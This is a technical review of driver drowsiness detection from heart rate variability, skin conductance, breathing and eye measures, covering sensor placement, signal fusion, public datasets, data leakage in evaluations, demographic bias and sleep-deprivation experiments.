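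Heart rate alone is a poor guide to whether a particular driver is sleepy. One of the 11 drivers had a rested heart rate of 60.9 beats per minute, while another's was 67.3 after sleep deprivation, so no single threshold could separate the two states. Many other things also affect these signals. A hot cabin makes the driver sweat, and stress speeds up the heart. The analysis in *Which psychosocial job demands matter most for parasympathetic heart rate variability?* corrects for age, sex, body mass index, caffeine, nicotine, alcohol, illness and medication, because all of them can affect the heartbeat. Caffeine is a particular problem because tired drivers drink coffee to stay awake. According to *High-Intensity Intermittent Exercise and its Effects on Heart Rate Variability*, studies of caffeine's effect conflict, depending on whether people drink coffee regularly. Parasympathetic influence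 on the heart may also rise at night, even in someone who feels alert.

### From an electrical trace to heart rate variability

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a tall, narrow spike called the R wave. Software filters out slow drift and electrical noise, finds the top of each R wave and measures the time to the next one. The variation in these intervals is called heart rate variability (HRV). Even a healthy heart at rest speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out.

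*An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* (Shaffer and Ginsberg, 2017) identifies RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences, as the HRV measure that best reflects the vagus nerve's influence over short periods. To calculate it, the software takes the difference between each interval between heartbeats and the next, squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root.

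Suppose four intervals last 800, 820, 790 and 830 milliseconds. The differences are 20, −30 and 40, and their squares are 400, 900 and 1,600. The squares average 967, and the square root of that, the RMSSD, is about 31 milliseconds. If the software misses the beat between the last two intervals, it records 800, 820 and 1,620. The differences are then 20 and 800, and the RMSSD rises to about 566 milliseconds.

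A longer recording reduces the error but does not remove it. In a five-minute recording at 75 beats a minute, a single missed beat raises RMSSD by about 35 milliseconds, from 31 to about 66. Sleepiness has a smaller effect. Duverger, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Vigilance While Driving*, kept 12 healthy young adults awake in a laboratory for 30 hours and had them drive a simulator every two hours. To exclude other influences, the researchers kept them seated in dim light at a steady temperature and gave them identical snacks every hour. Average RMSSD rose by 14 milliseconds, from 53 in the first drive to 67 in the last.

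The data must therefore be cleaned. Duverger and colleagues deleted intervals shorter than 500 or longer than 1,500 milliseconds, as well as any more than three standard deviations from the average for that recording. The fixed limits would remove the false interval of 1,620 milliseconds. But at 90 beats a minute, a missed beat produces an interval of only 1,333 milliseconds, which only the standard-deviation rule could catch. The researchers also checked the detected beats by eye, which nobody can do in a moving car. The 1,500-millisecond limit would also delete real intervals from some very fit people, whose resting heart rates are below 40 beats a minute.

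Even with clean data, people differ far more from one another than each person does between being rested and tired. The standard deviation of RMSSD among the 12 rested participants was 50 milliseconds, more than three times the average change over the experiment. A detector therefore needs a baseline for each driver. As with a camera system, the driver may already be sleepy when the system records it. A single model for all drivers is hard to build. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which a model developed for one age group did not suit another.

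### Heart rhythms that take minutes to measure

Software can also split the variation in heartbeat intervals into faster and slower rhythms. The high-frequency band, from 0.15 to 0.40 cycles a second, mostly follows breathing. The low-frequency band, from 0.04 to 0.15 cycles a second, arises partly from the body's regulation of blood pressure. The strength of the variation in each band is called its power, and many drowsiness studies use the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency power (LF/HF).

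Shaffer and Ginsberg advise recording at least six full cycles of a rhythm. The slowest wave in the low-frequency band lasts 25 seconds, so six cycles take two and a half minutes. The ratio of low- to high-frequency power (LF/HF) also requires nearly complete data. *Objectively Monitoring Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Patient Symptoms During Clinical Trials With Sensors* found that a five-minute window needed about 88% of its data for a reliable RMSSD and about 99% for a reliable LF/HF. At 75 beats a minute, that allows about 45 missing beats for RMSSD but only three or four for LF/HF.

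Researchers have often treated LF/HF as a measure of the balance between the two branches of the nervous system and expected it to fall as drivers get sleepy. *Home-Based Dynamics of Sleepiness-Related Conditions Starting at Biological Evening and Later* cites several driving studies in which it fell and others in which it rose, including a motorway study where it increased with the driver's KSS score. The effort of fighting sleep may have raised the ratio in some drivers.

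More basically, the ratio's two bands don't cleanly separate the two branches. Shaffer and Ginsberg report that about half the variation in the low-frequency band comes from the parasympathetic branch, which the high-frequency band is supposed to represent. The ratio can also change with breathing rate. If a driver slows from 12 breaths a minute to 8, the breathing rhythm drops from 0.20 to 0.13 cycles a second and crosses into the low-frequency band, so the ratio rises sharply, as if the driver had become more alert. Carter, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for rigor and reproducibility of heart rate variability*, advise against using HRV as a specific measure of sympathetic activity or of the balance between the branches.

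Long windows also delay any warning. Duverger and colleagues used five-minute windows that moved forward 30 seconds at a time, so each reading shared nine-tenths of its data with the previous one. At 75 beats per minute, a three-second microsleep covers only about four of the 375 heartbeats in such a window. HRV may therefore reveal a gradual decline but not sudden sleep. Shaffer and Ginsberg think one minute may be enough for RMSSD in healthy people at rest, if errors are carefully removed.

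### Sweat and skin conductance

An electrodermal activity (EDA) sensor applies a small voltage between two points on the skin and measures the current. Sweat conducts electricity because it contains salt, so conductance rises as the sweat ducts fill. The signal has a tonic part, which drifts over minutes, and a phasic part, which rises briefly and then fades. Each phasic rise begins a second or more after a stimulus such as a sudden noise. A drowsy driver should have a lower tonic level and fewer or smaller phasic responses.

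*Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* gives a normal range of 2 to 20 microsiemens for skin conductance and treats anything below 2 as drowsy. This cutoff is too crude for a warning system. One driver's level could fall from 15 to 5 and still count as normal, while an alert driver with dry skin might stay below 2 for the whole journey.

The same review reports that grip strength and eyelid closure strongly affect the phasic skin conductance signal, and lists this as an advantage because both change with drowsiness. But grip can also cause errors, because drivers squeeze the wheel on a bend and loosen their hold on a straight road, which changes how firmly the skin presses on the electrodes. A relaxed grip can therefore look like reduced sweating even if the driver is fully awake. Stress also raises skin conductance, so a frightening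 moment in traffic could hide the effect of drowsiness.

### Breathing rate and depth

An adult at rest takes about 12 to 20 breaths a minute. A stretchable belt around the chest can record each breath as a wave, and engineers have also built pressure-sensitive material into seat belts. The number of waves per minute gives the breathing rate, and their height from trough to peak gives the depth. Some systems also measure how much the rate varies, because this variation changes as a person becomes drowsy.

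Breathing rate is easier to compare between drivers than breathing depth, because measured depth also depends on the sensor, the tightness of the belt, the driver's coat and whether the driver is leaning forward. Talking and sighing disturb both measures. *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* concludes that few drowsiness systems use breathing rate because noise and movement easily spoil it.

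### Where to put the sensor

The sensors that give the clearest signal also ask the most of the driver.

| Sensor | Contact | Signal quality | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest electrodes or strap | Bare skin | Sharp R waves, suitable for HRV | The driver must put it on before driving |
| Steering-wheel electrodes | Both hands | ECG stops when a hand leaves the wheel | Nothing to wear, but gloves block it |
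| Seat or seat-belt sensor | Through clothing | Weaker, and road vibration disturbs it | Works without any action by the driver |
| Wristband | Skin of the wrist | Good pulse at rest, worse with movement | Many people own one, but they must wear and charge it |
| Radar | None | Good heart rate, poor timing of single beats | Works in the dark |
| Video of skin colour | None | Very weak, and light and head movement disturb it | Can share a camera already in the car |

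Most of the studies that Lu and colleagues reviewed used gel electrodes, which are more practical in a laboratory than in everyday driving. *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a commercial chest band as a less intrusive alternative to recording brain waves. A steering wheel can record an ECG by measuring the voltage between the driver's two hands, but the circuit breaks whenever the driver takes a hand off the wheel to change gear, and the method doesn't work at all during hands-free driving.

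A wristband shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs some of the light, so the reading dips with each pulse. Beats are harder to time exactly than with an ECG because the pulse wave is rounder than an R wave and reaches the wrist after a slightly varying delay. In one comparison that Shaffer and Ginsberg cite, optical sensors and ECG differed by less than 6% on most HRV measures but by 29.9% on pNN50, the share of successive intervals that differ by more than 50 milliseconds. Severe sleepiness may still cause changes large enough to detect. Using a commercial wearable on real roads, Lu, Karlsson and colleagues found lower heart rates and greater overall variability during severely sleepy episodes.

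Radar detects the tiny movements of the chest wall that each heartbeat causes. *Peak Detection Algorithm for Vital Sign Detection Using Doppler Radar Sensors* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) reports a test on six people in their twenties who lay on a bed about 40 centimetres from the antennas. The radar's heart rate was 96.8% accurate compared with an ECG, but its HRV was badly wrong. In one-minute windows while the participants were awake, RMSSD, a measure of HRV, averaged about 49 milliseconds from the ECG and 292 from the radar. The radar detected nearly the right number of beats, but it placed many of them too early or too late because the waves in its signal had no sharp peak. A car would be harder, because the driver moves and the whole seat vibrates. Kim and colleagues note that ordinary filters cannot remove body movement, because its frequency is similar to the heartbeat's.

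A camera can also detect the pulse without touching the driver. Each heartbeat sends blood into the face, which changes the skin's colour too slightly for the eye to see. The software averages the colour over a patch of forehead or cheek in every frame, then looks for a rhythm within the normal range of heart rates. Passing shadows and head movements can change the colour far more than the pulse does. The near-infrared cameras common in cars also receive a weaker pulse signal than ordinary colour cameras, because blood absorbs less near-infrared light than green light. Heartbeats are also hard to time precisely, because the 33-millisecond gap between frames is longer than the 31-millisecond RMSSD in the worked example. Software can estimate when the pulse peaks between two frames, but only if the signal is clean.

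### Combining the signals with a camera

Early fusion is one of two main ways to combine body signals with camera measurements. It puts all the measurements, such as PERCLOS, heart rate and skin conductance, into a single model. The model can then learn combinations, for instance that a falling heart rate matters more when the eyelids are also drooping. But the designer has to line up an eye measurement that changes 30 times a second with an HRV value that describes the past five minutes. If the driver lifts a hand from the wheel, part of the input disappears, and the model needs training to handle the gap.

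In late fusion, each sensor has its own model, and the system combines their results at the end. Suppose the camera model gives a 40% probability of drowsiness and the heart model gives 80%. If the camera has a weight of 0.7 and the heart sensor 0.3, the combined score is 52%, which triggers a warning set at 50%. If the heart sensor drops out, the system can use the camera's 40% alone and give no warning. Late fusion handles missing sensors better, but it cannot learn how the raw signals interact.

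The rule for combining detector results greatly affects false alarms. For example, a camera detector and a heart detector might each have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, with independent errors. If either one can trigger a warning, sensitivity rises to 99%, but the system wrongly flags 573 of the 5,880 alert minutes in the earlier example, compared with 294 for one detector alone. If both must agree, it wrongly flags only about 15 minutes, but sensitivity falls to 81%. In practice the errors will partly coincide, because a rough road can blur the camera image and disturb the heart sensor at the same time.

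### Do the same signs appear in every kind of drowsiness?

Studies make people tired in different ways, and *Heart rate variability as an indicator for driver fatigue* suggests that this may be one reason why their HRV results conflict. Wang, Ayas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors*, looked for signs that hold regardless of the cause by analysing four existing datasets:

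- **Physical fatigue:** 12 people exercised without driving, and the two minutes before and after counted as "normal" and "fatigue".
- **Low arousal:** 27 people supervised a partly automated car on a monotonous drive of up to an hour and a half, and raters judged their drowsiness from video of their faces.
- **Sleep deprivation:** 63 people who had slept less than six hours spent an hour in a car that drove itself, and rated themselves on the KSS.
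- **Mental fatigue:** 42 people did memory, arithmetic and visual search tasks during two and a half hours of automated driving, and rated themselves on the KSS every five minutes.

For the self-ratings, a KSS score of 7 or more counted as drowsy and a score below 6 as awake. The researchers calculated 32 features and kept 14 after removing those that largely duplicated one another. They then ran logistic regressions on each dataset separately and on all four together. Logistic regression estimates how the odds of a "drowsy" label change as each feature rises. The table shows the direction of each statistically significant link with drowsiness or fatigue. A dash means the feature was dropped from the model or had no significant link.

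| Feature | Physical fatigue | Low arousal | Sleep deprivation | Mental fatigue | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Up | Up | Probably down | – | Up |
| RMSSD | – | – | – | Up | Down |
| LF/HF | Down | – | – | – | – |
| Breathing rate | Up | Down | – | – | – |
| Breathing depth | – | Up | – | – | Down |
| Variation in breath length | – | – | Down | – | – |
| Mean tonic conductance | Up | – | – | – | – |
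| Minimum tonic conductance | Up | Down | – | – | Down |
| Maximum tonic conductance | – | – | – | Up | – |
| Size of phasic responses | – | – | – | – | Down |
| Number of phasic responses | – | Up | – | – | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude from their combined model that a faster but steadier heartbeat, shallower breathing and lower skin conductance are robust signs of drowsiness. The separate models give little support for this, since no feature moved in the same direction in all four datasets. RMSSD (a measure of beat-to-beat variation in heart rate) and breathing depth each remained in only one separate model, and in the opposite direction to the combined result.

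The heart rate result also conflicts with the slowing that Lu and colleagues found in almost every study. The exercise data explain part of the difference, since the heart still beats fast just after exercise, but heart rate also rose with drowsiness on the monotonous drive. For the sleep-deprived drivers, the paper reports a coefficient of 0.06 with a 95% confidence interval of −0.11 to −0.01. The estimate should lie inside the interval, and −0.06 is the midpoint, so the paper probably left out a minus sign. If so, the sleep-deprived drivers' hearts slowed, as in other studies.

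Differences in equipment may also have distorted the combined model. The coefficient for minimum skin conductance is 2.97 in the exercise data and −0.0002 in the low-arousal data. This gap is so large that the devices probably recorded on different scales. The paper describes resampling and filtering the signals but not converting them to a common scale.

The differences between causes of drowsiness are more convincing than the signs they share. Breathing sped up with physical fatigue and slowed with low arousal, so a detector trained on the exercise data could mistake a drowsy driver's slow breathing for alertness. Wang and colleagues also found that the odds of a "drowsy" label were much lower for mental fatigue than for the other causes, 0.04 times the odds for physical fatigue or low arousal and 0.19 times those for sleep deprivation.

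The type of label also made a large difference. The odds of a "drowsy" label were 12.16 times higher with objective labels than with self-ratings (95% confidence interval 3.28 to 45.12). If 20% of self-ratings were "drowsy", odds 12 times higher would mean that about 75% of objective labels were. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that objective methods are more sensitive, though they accept that these methods may also produce more false positives. But the objective labels all came from the exercise and low-arousal datasets, and the self-ratings from the other two. People in the first two datasets may have been more tired, and in the exercise data the "fatigue" label meant only that the person had just exercised. Researchers would have to label the same drivers both ways during the same drives to separate the effect of the label from that of the experiment.

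## Tests on recorded video and sensor datasets

Most published accuracy figures for drowsiness detectors come from recordings rather than from cars in use. Researchers train a model on one part of a set of labelled videos or sensor signals and test it on another. *Drowsiness Detection in Drivers* (2025), a systematic review of 81 studies that used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), found a median accuracy of 95.2%. Ghaffari fam, Sarbazi and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Drowsiness Detection using Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques*, reviewed 69 studies of camera-based detectors and found median accuracies of 94.5% for deep learning and 91.8% for older methods.

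When a paper compared several models, Ghaffari fam and colleagues recorded only the best one, so their medians are medians of best results. The papers also measure different things. The top score in their review, 100%, is for detecting closed eyes, as is the 92% that Sawant and colleagues report from ten people at a laptop. Detecting closed eyes is only an early step towards detecting drowsiness.

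Few of the tests involved real roads. In the 2025 review, 63 studies used only simulated conditions, 15 used real-world data and three used both. Ghaffari fam and colleagues put the real-world share at 20.3%. They also rated 27 of the 69 studies they reviewed at high risk of bias because of weaknesses in how the researchers built the dataset, labelled it or checked the model. It also matters whether the people tested were really sleepy and whether the model had been trained on data from the same people.

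### The public datasets

Of the 69 studies, 46 recorded their own data, 18 used public datasets and five did both. Other groups can rarely check results from private recordings, so public datasets are the main basis for comparing methods. The table describes four of the best-known public datasets.

| Dataset | People | Recording | Labels | Drowsiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTHU-DDD | 36 | Infrared video at a simulator wheel, in day and night lighting, with and without glasses or sunglasses | Drowsy or normal for each frame, plus the state of the eyes, head and mouth | Acted |
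| YawDD | 107 | Video in the driver's seat while pretending to drive | Normal, talking or singing, yawning | Not labelled, only yawning |
| UTA-RLDD | 60 | Phone or webcam video indoors, three recordings of about ten minutes each | Alert, low vigilance or drowsy, by self-rating | Real |
| DROZY | 14 | Near-infrared video in a laboratory, with brain-wave and eye-movement signals | Level of alertness, with some levels missing for some people | Real |

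The people recorded for NTHU-DDD sat in a car seat and played a racing game with a wheel and pedals while making various facial expressions. *Drivers Drowsiness Detection using Condition-Adaptive Representation Learning Framework* (2019) says the dataset was made with a simulator because recording drowsy people on real roads is too difficult and dangerous. But someone playing a racing game is probably wide awake. In the version that Zaman and colleagues used, 36,030 of the 66,521 images are labeled "drowsy". If none of the players was sleepy, a detector that measured sleepiness perfectly would classify every image as "not drowsy" and be 46% accurate.

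According to *Long-term Multi-granularity Deep Framework for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2018), another weakness of the labels is that they may depend on what happened several seconds earlier. A frame showing an ordinary face with open eyes can therefore be labelled drowsy. The researchers relabelled some of the videos to match what was visible at each moment.

YawDD is better balanced by sex, with 57 men and 50 women, and includes people with beards, glasses and sunglasses. *Driver Drowsiness Detection Using Ensemble Convolutional Neural Networks on YawDD* (2021) uses it to detect drowsiness from yawning. The labels describe only what the mouth is doing, so a high score on YawDD shows that a model can distinguish yawning from talking or singing.

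UTA-RLDD was the first large public collection of videos of real drowsiness. For *A Realistic Dataset and Baseline Temporal Model for Early Drowsiness Detection* (2019), Ghoddoosian, Galib and Athitsos asked volunteers to film themselves whenever they felt alert, slightly sleepy or very sleepy. Alert meant 1 to 3 on the KSS, low vigilance meant 6 or 7, and drowsy meant 8 or 9. The researchers watched every video and discarded those in which people were clearly faking. The volunteers were reading or watching something on a laptop, and the videos have no night lighting or vibration from a moving car. Ghoddoosian and colleagues do not claim that their results represent driving.

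DROZY also shows people who were actually sleepy, but it includes only 14 people, all filmed with the same camera and background. *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke, 2019) mentions a group that rejected DROZY because the sensor patches on people's faces could interfere with the results.

Researchers building later datasets have not settled on either acted or real sleepiness. The Driver Monitoring Dataset of 2020 marks individual blinks frame by frame, but its participants acted out yawns and microsleeps on instruction. In *Blinking Beyond EAR*, Wolter, Berrio Perez and Shan (2025) found that some of the dataset's labels merged two blinks into one. They also cite UL-DD, a dataset from July 2025 that combines video with biometric signals and behavioural data.

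Drowsiness is easier to detect when it is acted. Ghoddoosian and colleagues note that pretended drowsiness tends to be obvious and even exaggerated, and they consider it an open question how much such videos help a model recognise real drowsiness. An actor can yawn, nod and close their eyes on request, but probably cannot imitate the slight slowing of the eyelids that appears before those signs.

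### How a model can recognise the person instead of the state

A model can also score almost 100% on real drowsiness without learning anything about it. Suppose a researcher cuts the 180 videos of UTA-RLDD into frames. At 25 frames a second, a ten-minute video yields 15,000 frames, all with the same label and many nearly identical. If the researcher shuffles the frames from all the videos and puts 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set, many test frames will be nearly identical to training frames.

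Every person now appears in both the training and test sets. For any test frame, there is a 96% chance that the training set contains at least one of the two frames next to it, taken 0.04 seconds earlier or later. The model can match the test frame to this near-copy and repeat its label. Volunteers had 20 days to make their three recordings, so one person might wear a blue shirt in the alert video and a grey one in the drowsy video. The model could then label the frame correctly from the shirt, the lamp or the wall behind the person.

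Data leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model during training, as when near-identical frames of the same driver appear in both the training and test sets. Matching these frames does not work for a new driver, because the training set contains no near-copies of that person. To prevent leakage, researchers run a subject-independent test, in which they assign each person to either the training or the test set before extracting any frames.

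A dispute over a study on recognising hand gestures from drones shows how outsiders can spot leakage. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) argues that the study pooled video frames of six people and split them at random, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. A companion paper, *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), points to the study's accuracy curves as a warning sign. Accuracy on new data normally lags behind accuracy on the training data, but in this study the two rose together to nearly 100%.

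Zaman and colleagues' result on NTHU-DDD shows similar signs. Their network misclassified only 48 of 13,312 test images, an accuracy of 99.6%. The paper does not describe separating training and test images by person, and the test set contains 20.02% of the drowsy images and 20.01% of the others. Drawing frames at random gives such even shares, but assigning whole people to the test set rarely would. The 99.6% therefore probably measures how well the network classifies images that closely resemble its training images.

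Splitting a dataset by recording session keeps neighbouring frames in the same set, but a driver who contributes several sessions can still end up in both the training and test sets. *Dual-sensing driving detection model* (2025) used this kind of split, with 70 sessions for training, 15 for tuning and 15 for testing. It reports 98% accuracy for a camera combined with physiological signals, compared with 92% for the camera alone.

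Some scores include the training data. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) repeated a published method based on vehicle data and got lower results than the original. The researchers concluded that the original "correct rate" covered the training and test data together. A model that gets 100% on the 30% of the data it trained on and 80% on the remaining 70% would score 86% overall. The new study also took its labels from brain waves instead of self-ratings, so the scoring method may explain only part of the drop.

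Testing a model on people whose data it was trained on can still be useful, as long as the researchers disclose it. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) describes two tests of a model that reads brain waves. In the first, the model trains on 60% of a person's recording, is tuned on 20% and is scored on the remaining 20%. The second splits the people in the same proportions, so nobody appears in more than one set. The first test corresponds to a system calibrated to its owner, and the second to a system in a newly delivered car. One of the two datasets has only 11 people, which leaves about two for scoring in the second test.

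### Harder tests and lower scores

Systems generally score lower when researchers test them on people who were not in the training data, and lower still when the drowsiness is real rather than acted. The table compares some of the results.

| Method | Dataset | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' network | NTHU-DDD | Evaluation set, four people | 73% |
| *Long-term Multi-granularity Deep Framework for Driver Drowsiness Detection* | NTHU-DDD | Evaluation set | 90% |
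| Zaman and colleagues | NTHU-DDD | Probably random frames | 99.6% |
| Ghoddoosian and colleagues | UTA-RLDD | Unseen people, three levels | 65.2% |
| Human raters | UTA-RLDD | Three levels | 57.8% |
| Wolter and colleagues | UTA-RLDD | Unseen people, three levels | 52.5% |
| Wolter and colleagues | UTA-RLDD | Unseen people, alert or drowsy | 80.4% |

These are different models, so the gaps between their results do not measure leakage alone. Park and colleagues' early network classified each frame separately, while the 2018 system also followed changes over time, which may explain much of its improvement. A test on four people is also easily skewed, because one person with unusual eyes can affect a quarter of the result.

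Ghoddoosian and colleagues' baseline on UTA-RLDD is more informative because the participants were actually drowsy and the model was tested on people it had not been trained on. Their program measures how long each blink lasts, how far the lid moves, how fast the eye reopens and how often the person blinks. A recurrent network then estimates the level of drowsiness from the sequence of blinks. The researchers divided the 60 people into five groups of 12 and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

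The human raters were 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students, who watched the videos without sound and scored each one from 0 to 10. The network was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the raters. It rarely confused alert people with drowsy ones and classified each of those levels with over 80% accuracy. Most of its errors were on videos from the middle level, which it tended to classify as drowsy.

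The network also had two advantages that a system in a car would lack. It compared each person's blinks with a baseline from a video in which that person was known to be alert, and it classified each video of about ten minutes by its most common answer. For single stretches of 30 blinks, about two minutes at a normal blink rate, its accuracy was only 54%.

Such a dataset works well for comparing methods. On the same people and five groups, an ordinary recurrent network scored 61.4%, and a network with no memory of earlier blinks scored 57%. This is reasonable evidence that the order of the blinks carries information. Small differences are weaker evidence, since the 3.8 points between the two recurrent networks amount to about seven videos out of 180.

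Newer methods are not always more accurate. Wolter and colleagues replaced the eye aspect ratio with an estimated angle between the upper and lower eyelids, which changes less when the head turns. They used a simple classifier with only blink measurements and scored 52.5% on the three levels, below both the 2019 network and the human raters. They present this as a proof of concept. Accuracy rose to 80.4% when they left out the middle level, partly because guessing between two levels is right half the time. But that level, mild sleepiness, is the hardest to recognise and the one at which a warning would give the driver most time to stop.

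Studies can get better results with real driving data and better equipment. Ghoddoosian and colleagues cite an earlier study that reached 82.5% using 90 hours of real driving. It used a commercial sensor that recorded 60 frames a second, along with head movement and the car's speed and position. Nobody else can repeat the test because the data are private.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

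Testing on a different dataset changes the camera, lighting and labelling rules, which usually stay the same even in a subject-independent test. Ngxande and colleagues trained several networks on NTHU-DDD, DROZY and Closed Eyes in the Wild, a collection of pictures of open and closed eyes. The networks scored highly on held-out parts of the same datasets, but their accuracy fell substantially on a separate set of faces chosen to represent South African drivers. The researchers attribute this drop to overfitting, meaning that the networks had learned details specific to their training data.

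Differences in frame rate can cause part of such a drop. Wolter and colleagues animated a computer-generated face with blinks typical of alert and drowsy people, and rendered the same blinks at 10, 30 and 50 frames a second. A classifier trained and tested at 30 frames a second was 98% accurate, but one trained on a mixture of frame rates was only 69% accurate at that rate. At 50 frames a second, training on the mixture lowered accuracy from 92% to 46%. These percentages are rough because the test used only four signals of three minutes each. The cause is clearer, since the measured time that the eyelid took to close was 32% shorter at 50 frames a second than at 30. Drowsy eyelids close more slowly, so a model trained on slower video could rate a drowsy driver as more alert when used with a faster camera.

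Comparing separate studies can hide a drop in real-world performance. In the review *Drowsiness Detection in Drivers*, models tested on real-world data had a higher median accuracy (97.7%) than models tested in simulated conditions (95.8%). But in the few studies that tested the same model in both settings, the model usually performed worse in the real world. The review suggests that studies with poor real-world results may go unpublished.

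### Errors by skin tone, age, sex and eyewear

To find where the networks failed on South African faces, Ngxande and colleagues arranged the test pictures on a grid with similar faces close together, then coloured the grid by the size of the error. This avoided having to assign each person to a racial category. Darker-skinned faces gathered in one part of the grid, and the errors were concentrated among them. Cameras and lighting also differed between the training and test pictures, but a difference in equipment alone would not obviously cause larger errors on darker faces within the same test set.

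Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke tried to correct the problem in a second paper, *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019). A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other, one to produce artificial pictures and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers used it to create awake and drowsy versions of many faces. They found the real faces on which the detector did worst, selected artificial faces that resembled them, retrained the detector on these and repeated the process. They report that detection improved for the under-represented groups. The artificial faces can supply missing skin tones and facial features, but they cannot show how real sleepiness looks in people who have never been filmed while sleepy.

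Public datasets have too little data to show much about how accuracy varies with age or sex. UTA-RLDD has 51 men and nine women, with an average age of 25, and only 27 of its videos show women. If a detector's true accuracy for women were 65%, chance alone could put its score on 27 videos anywhere from about 47% to 83%, so even a large difference between the sexes could go unnoticed. *In-vehicle alertness monitoring for older adults* (2022) nevertheless used this dataset to train and test a detector meant for older drivers. Many other datasets consist of young local people, often students, and many papers do not report age, sex or ethnicity at all. UTA-RLDD lists ethnicity, but this is a poor substitute for measuring how wide each person's eyes are when open, which directly affects systems that use a fixed threshold for eye opening.

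Eyewear is easier to test because the same person can put glasses on and take them off. For *Iot-Enabled Real-Time Driver Monitoring System for Drowsiness and Alcohol Detection*, Usha Rani, Imran and colleagues filmed ten people aged 22 to 45 in a laboratory. Accuracy was 92.4% in normal light, 89.3% with prescription glasses and 87.5% in simulated night conditions. The false positive rate, the share of alert frames that the program wrongly classified as drowsy, was 7.1% in normal light, 8.6% with glasses and 10.3% at night. With a face mask, the system relied on head nods alone, and accuracy fell to 74.2% while the false positive rate rose to 15.4%.

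The direction of these differences is plausible, but their size is uncertain. The paper reports 1,443 test frames across all conditions, but its detailed results for normal light alone add up to that number, so it is unclear how many frames were used for the figures for glasses and darkness.

### From wrong frames to false alarms

The false positive rate for frames does not determine how often a driver would hear a false alarm. Usha Rani and colleagues' program analyses up to 15 frames a second, or 54,000 an hour. If it misclassifies 7.1% of them while the driver is alert, it makes about 3,800 errors an hour. The eye-closure alarm sounds only after three seconds of apparent closure, or 45 frames in a row. The errors could therefore cause no false alarms if they are scattered, or as many as 85 an hour if they come in unbroken runs, for example whenever the driver looks down at the instruments.

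Scoring the alarms would solve that problem, but the recordings are too short to measure rare false alarms. UTA-RLDD contains about ten hours of video of alert people. A detector that gave no false alarms in those ten hours could still average up to 0.3 an hour, at the 95% confidence level, or about two a week for someone who drives an hour a day.

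## Experiments with sleep-deprived drivers

Researchers keep people awake overnight or recruit them after a night shift, then have them drive a simulator or a specially equipped car to see whether a sign of drowsiness appears when their driving becomes dangerous. Most of these experiments test a measurement, such as PERCLOS or blink length, rather than a finished alarm. They can show whether the measurement is a sound basis for a warning, but they rarely show how often a driver would hear that warning.

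### Testing PERCLOS against lapses of attention

PERCLOS came from research in a driving simulator, but the laboratory study that later validated it involved no driving. In *Evaluation of techniques for ocular measurement as an index of fatigue*, Dinges, Mallis and colleagues (1998) kept 14 men awake for 42 hours. Every two hours, the men spent 20 minutes on the psychomotor vigilance task, pressing a button whenever a light appeared. The researchers counted lapses and compared PERCLOS with two brain-wave programs, two blink monitors and a head-position tracker.

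For each man, the researchers correlated the number of lapses in each of the 20 sessions with the reading from each device. The Federal Highway Administration brief lists results for the ten men whose videos could be scored. The correlations for PERCLOS ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 and averaged 0.88, while those for one blink monitor ranged from −0.48 to 0.90. PERCLOS also followed the lapses more closely than the men's own ratings of their sleepiness did.

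These high figures come from comparing sessions over nearly two days. Lapses become more common during a night without sleep, so any measure that also rises through the night will correlate well with them across sessions. Every device did worse at tracking lapses minute by minute, which is what a system in a car has to do.

The 42% of men who lapsed most accounted for 69% of all lapses. PERCLOS worked about equally well for them and for the other men, whereas one blink monitor did much worse with the men who lapsed less. That consistency is an advantage in a product. When four of the men repeated the experiment six months later, each became drowsy on much the same timetable as before. If that holds more widely, a system could learn its owner's pattern and reuse it.

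### From the laboratory to the driving seat

*PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) reviewed the studies that followed. In several button-pressing tests, PERCLOS again predicted lapses better than other measures. In simulated driving, other measures usually performed better, including blink duration, steering, and a combination of brain waves and eye movements, though none did so consistently. Drivers check mirrors and turn their heads, which hides their eyes from the camera, whereas people taking a button-pressing test watch one spot for a light.

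Sleep loss does not always raise the measured amount of eye closure either. The table gives some of the driving studies that Abe lists.

| Drivers | Setting | Sleep loss | Time with eyes closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 professional drivers | Simulator | 24 hours awake | Rose |
| 13 adults | Simulator | 4 hours of sleep, compared with 8 | Rose |
| 41 adults in three groups | Simulator | None, 2 hours or 4 hours | No change |
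| 22 young adults, Copilot camera | Simulator | One night without sleep | No change |
| The same 22, Optalert glasses | Simulator | One night without sleep | Rose |
| 27 nurses | Commute on public roads | Night shift | Rose |
| 16 night-shift workers | Closed track | Night shift | No change |

The 22 young adults are the most useful case because two devices recorded them at the same time. The glasses detected more eye closure after the sleepless night but the Copilot camera did not, so the camera must have missed the change. Abe suggests this happened because the camera took only three pictures a second and worked only when the driver looked in certain directions.

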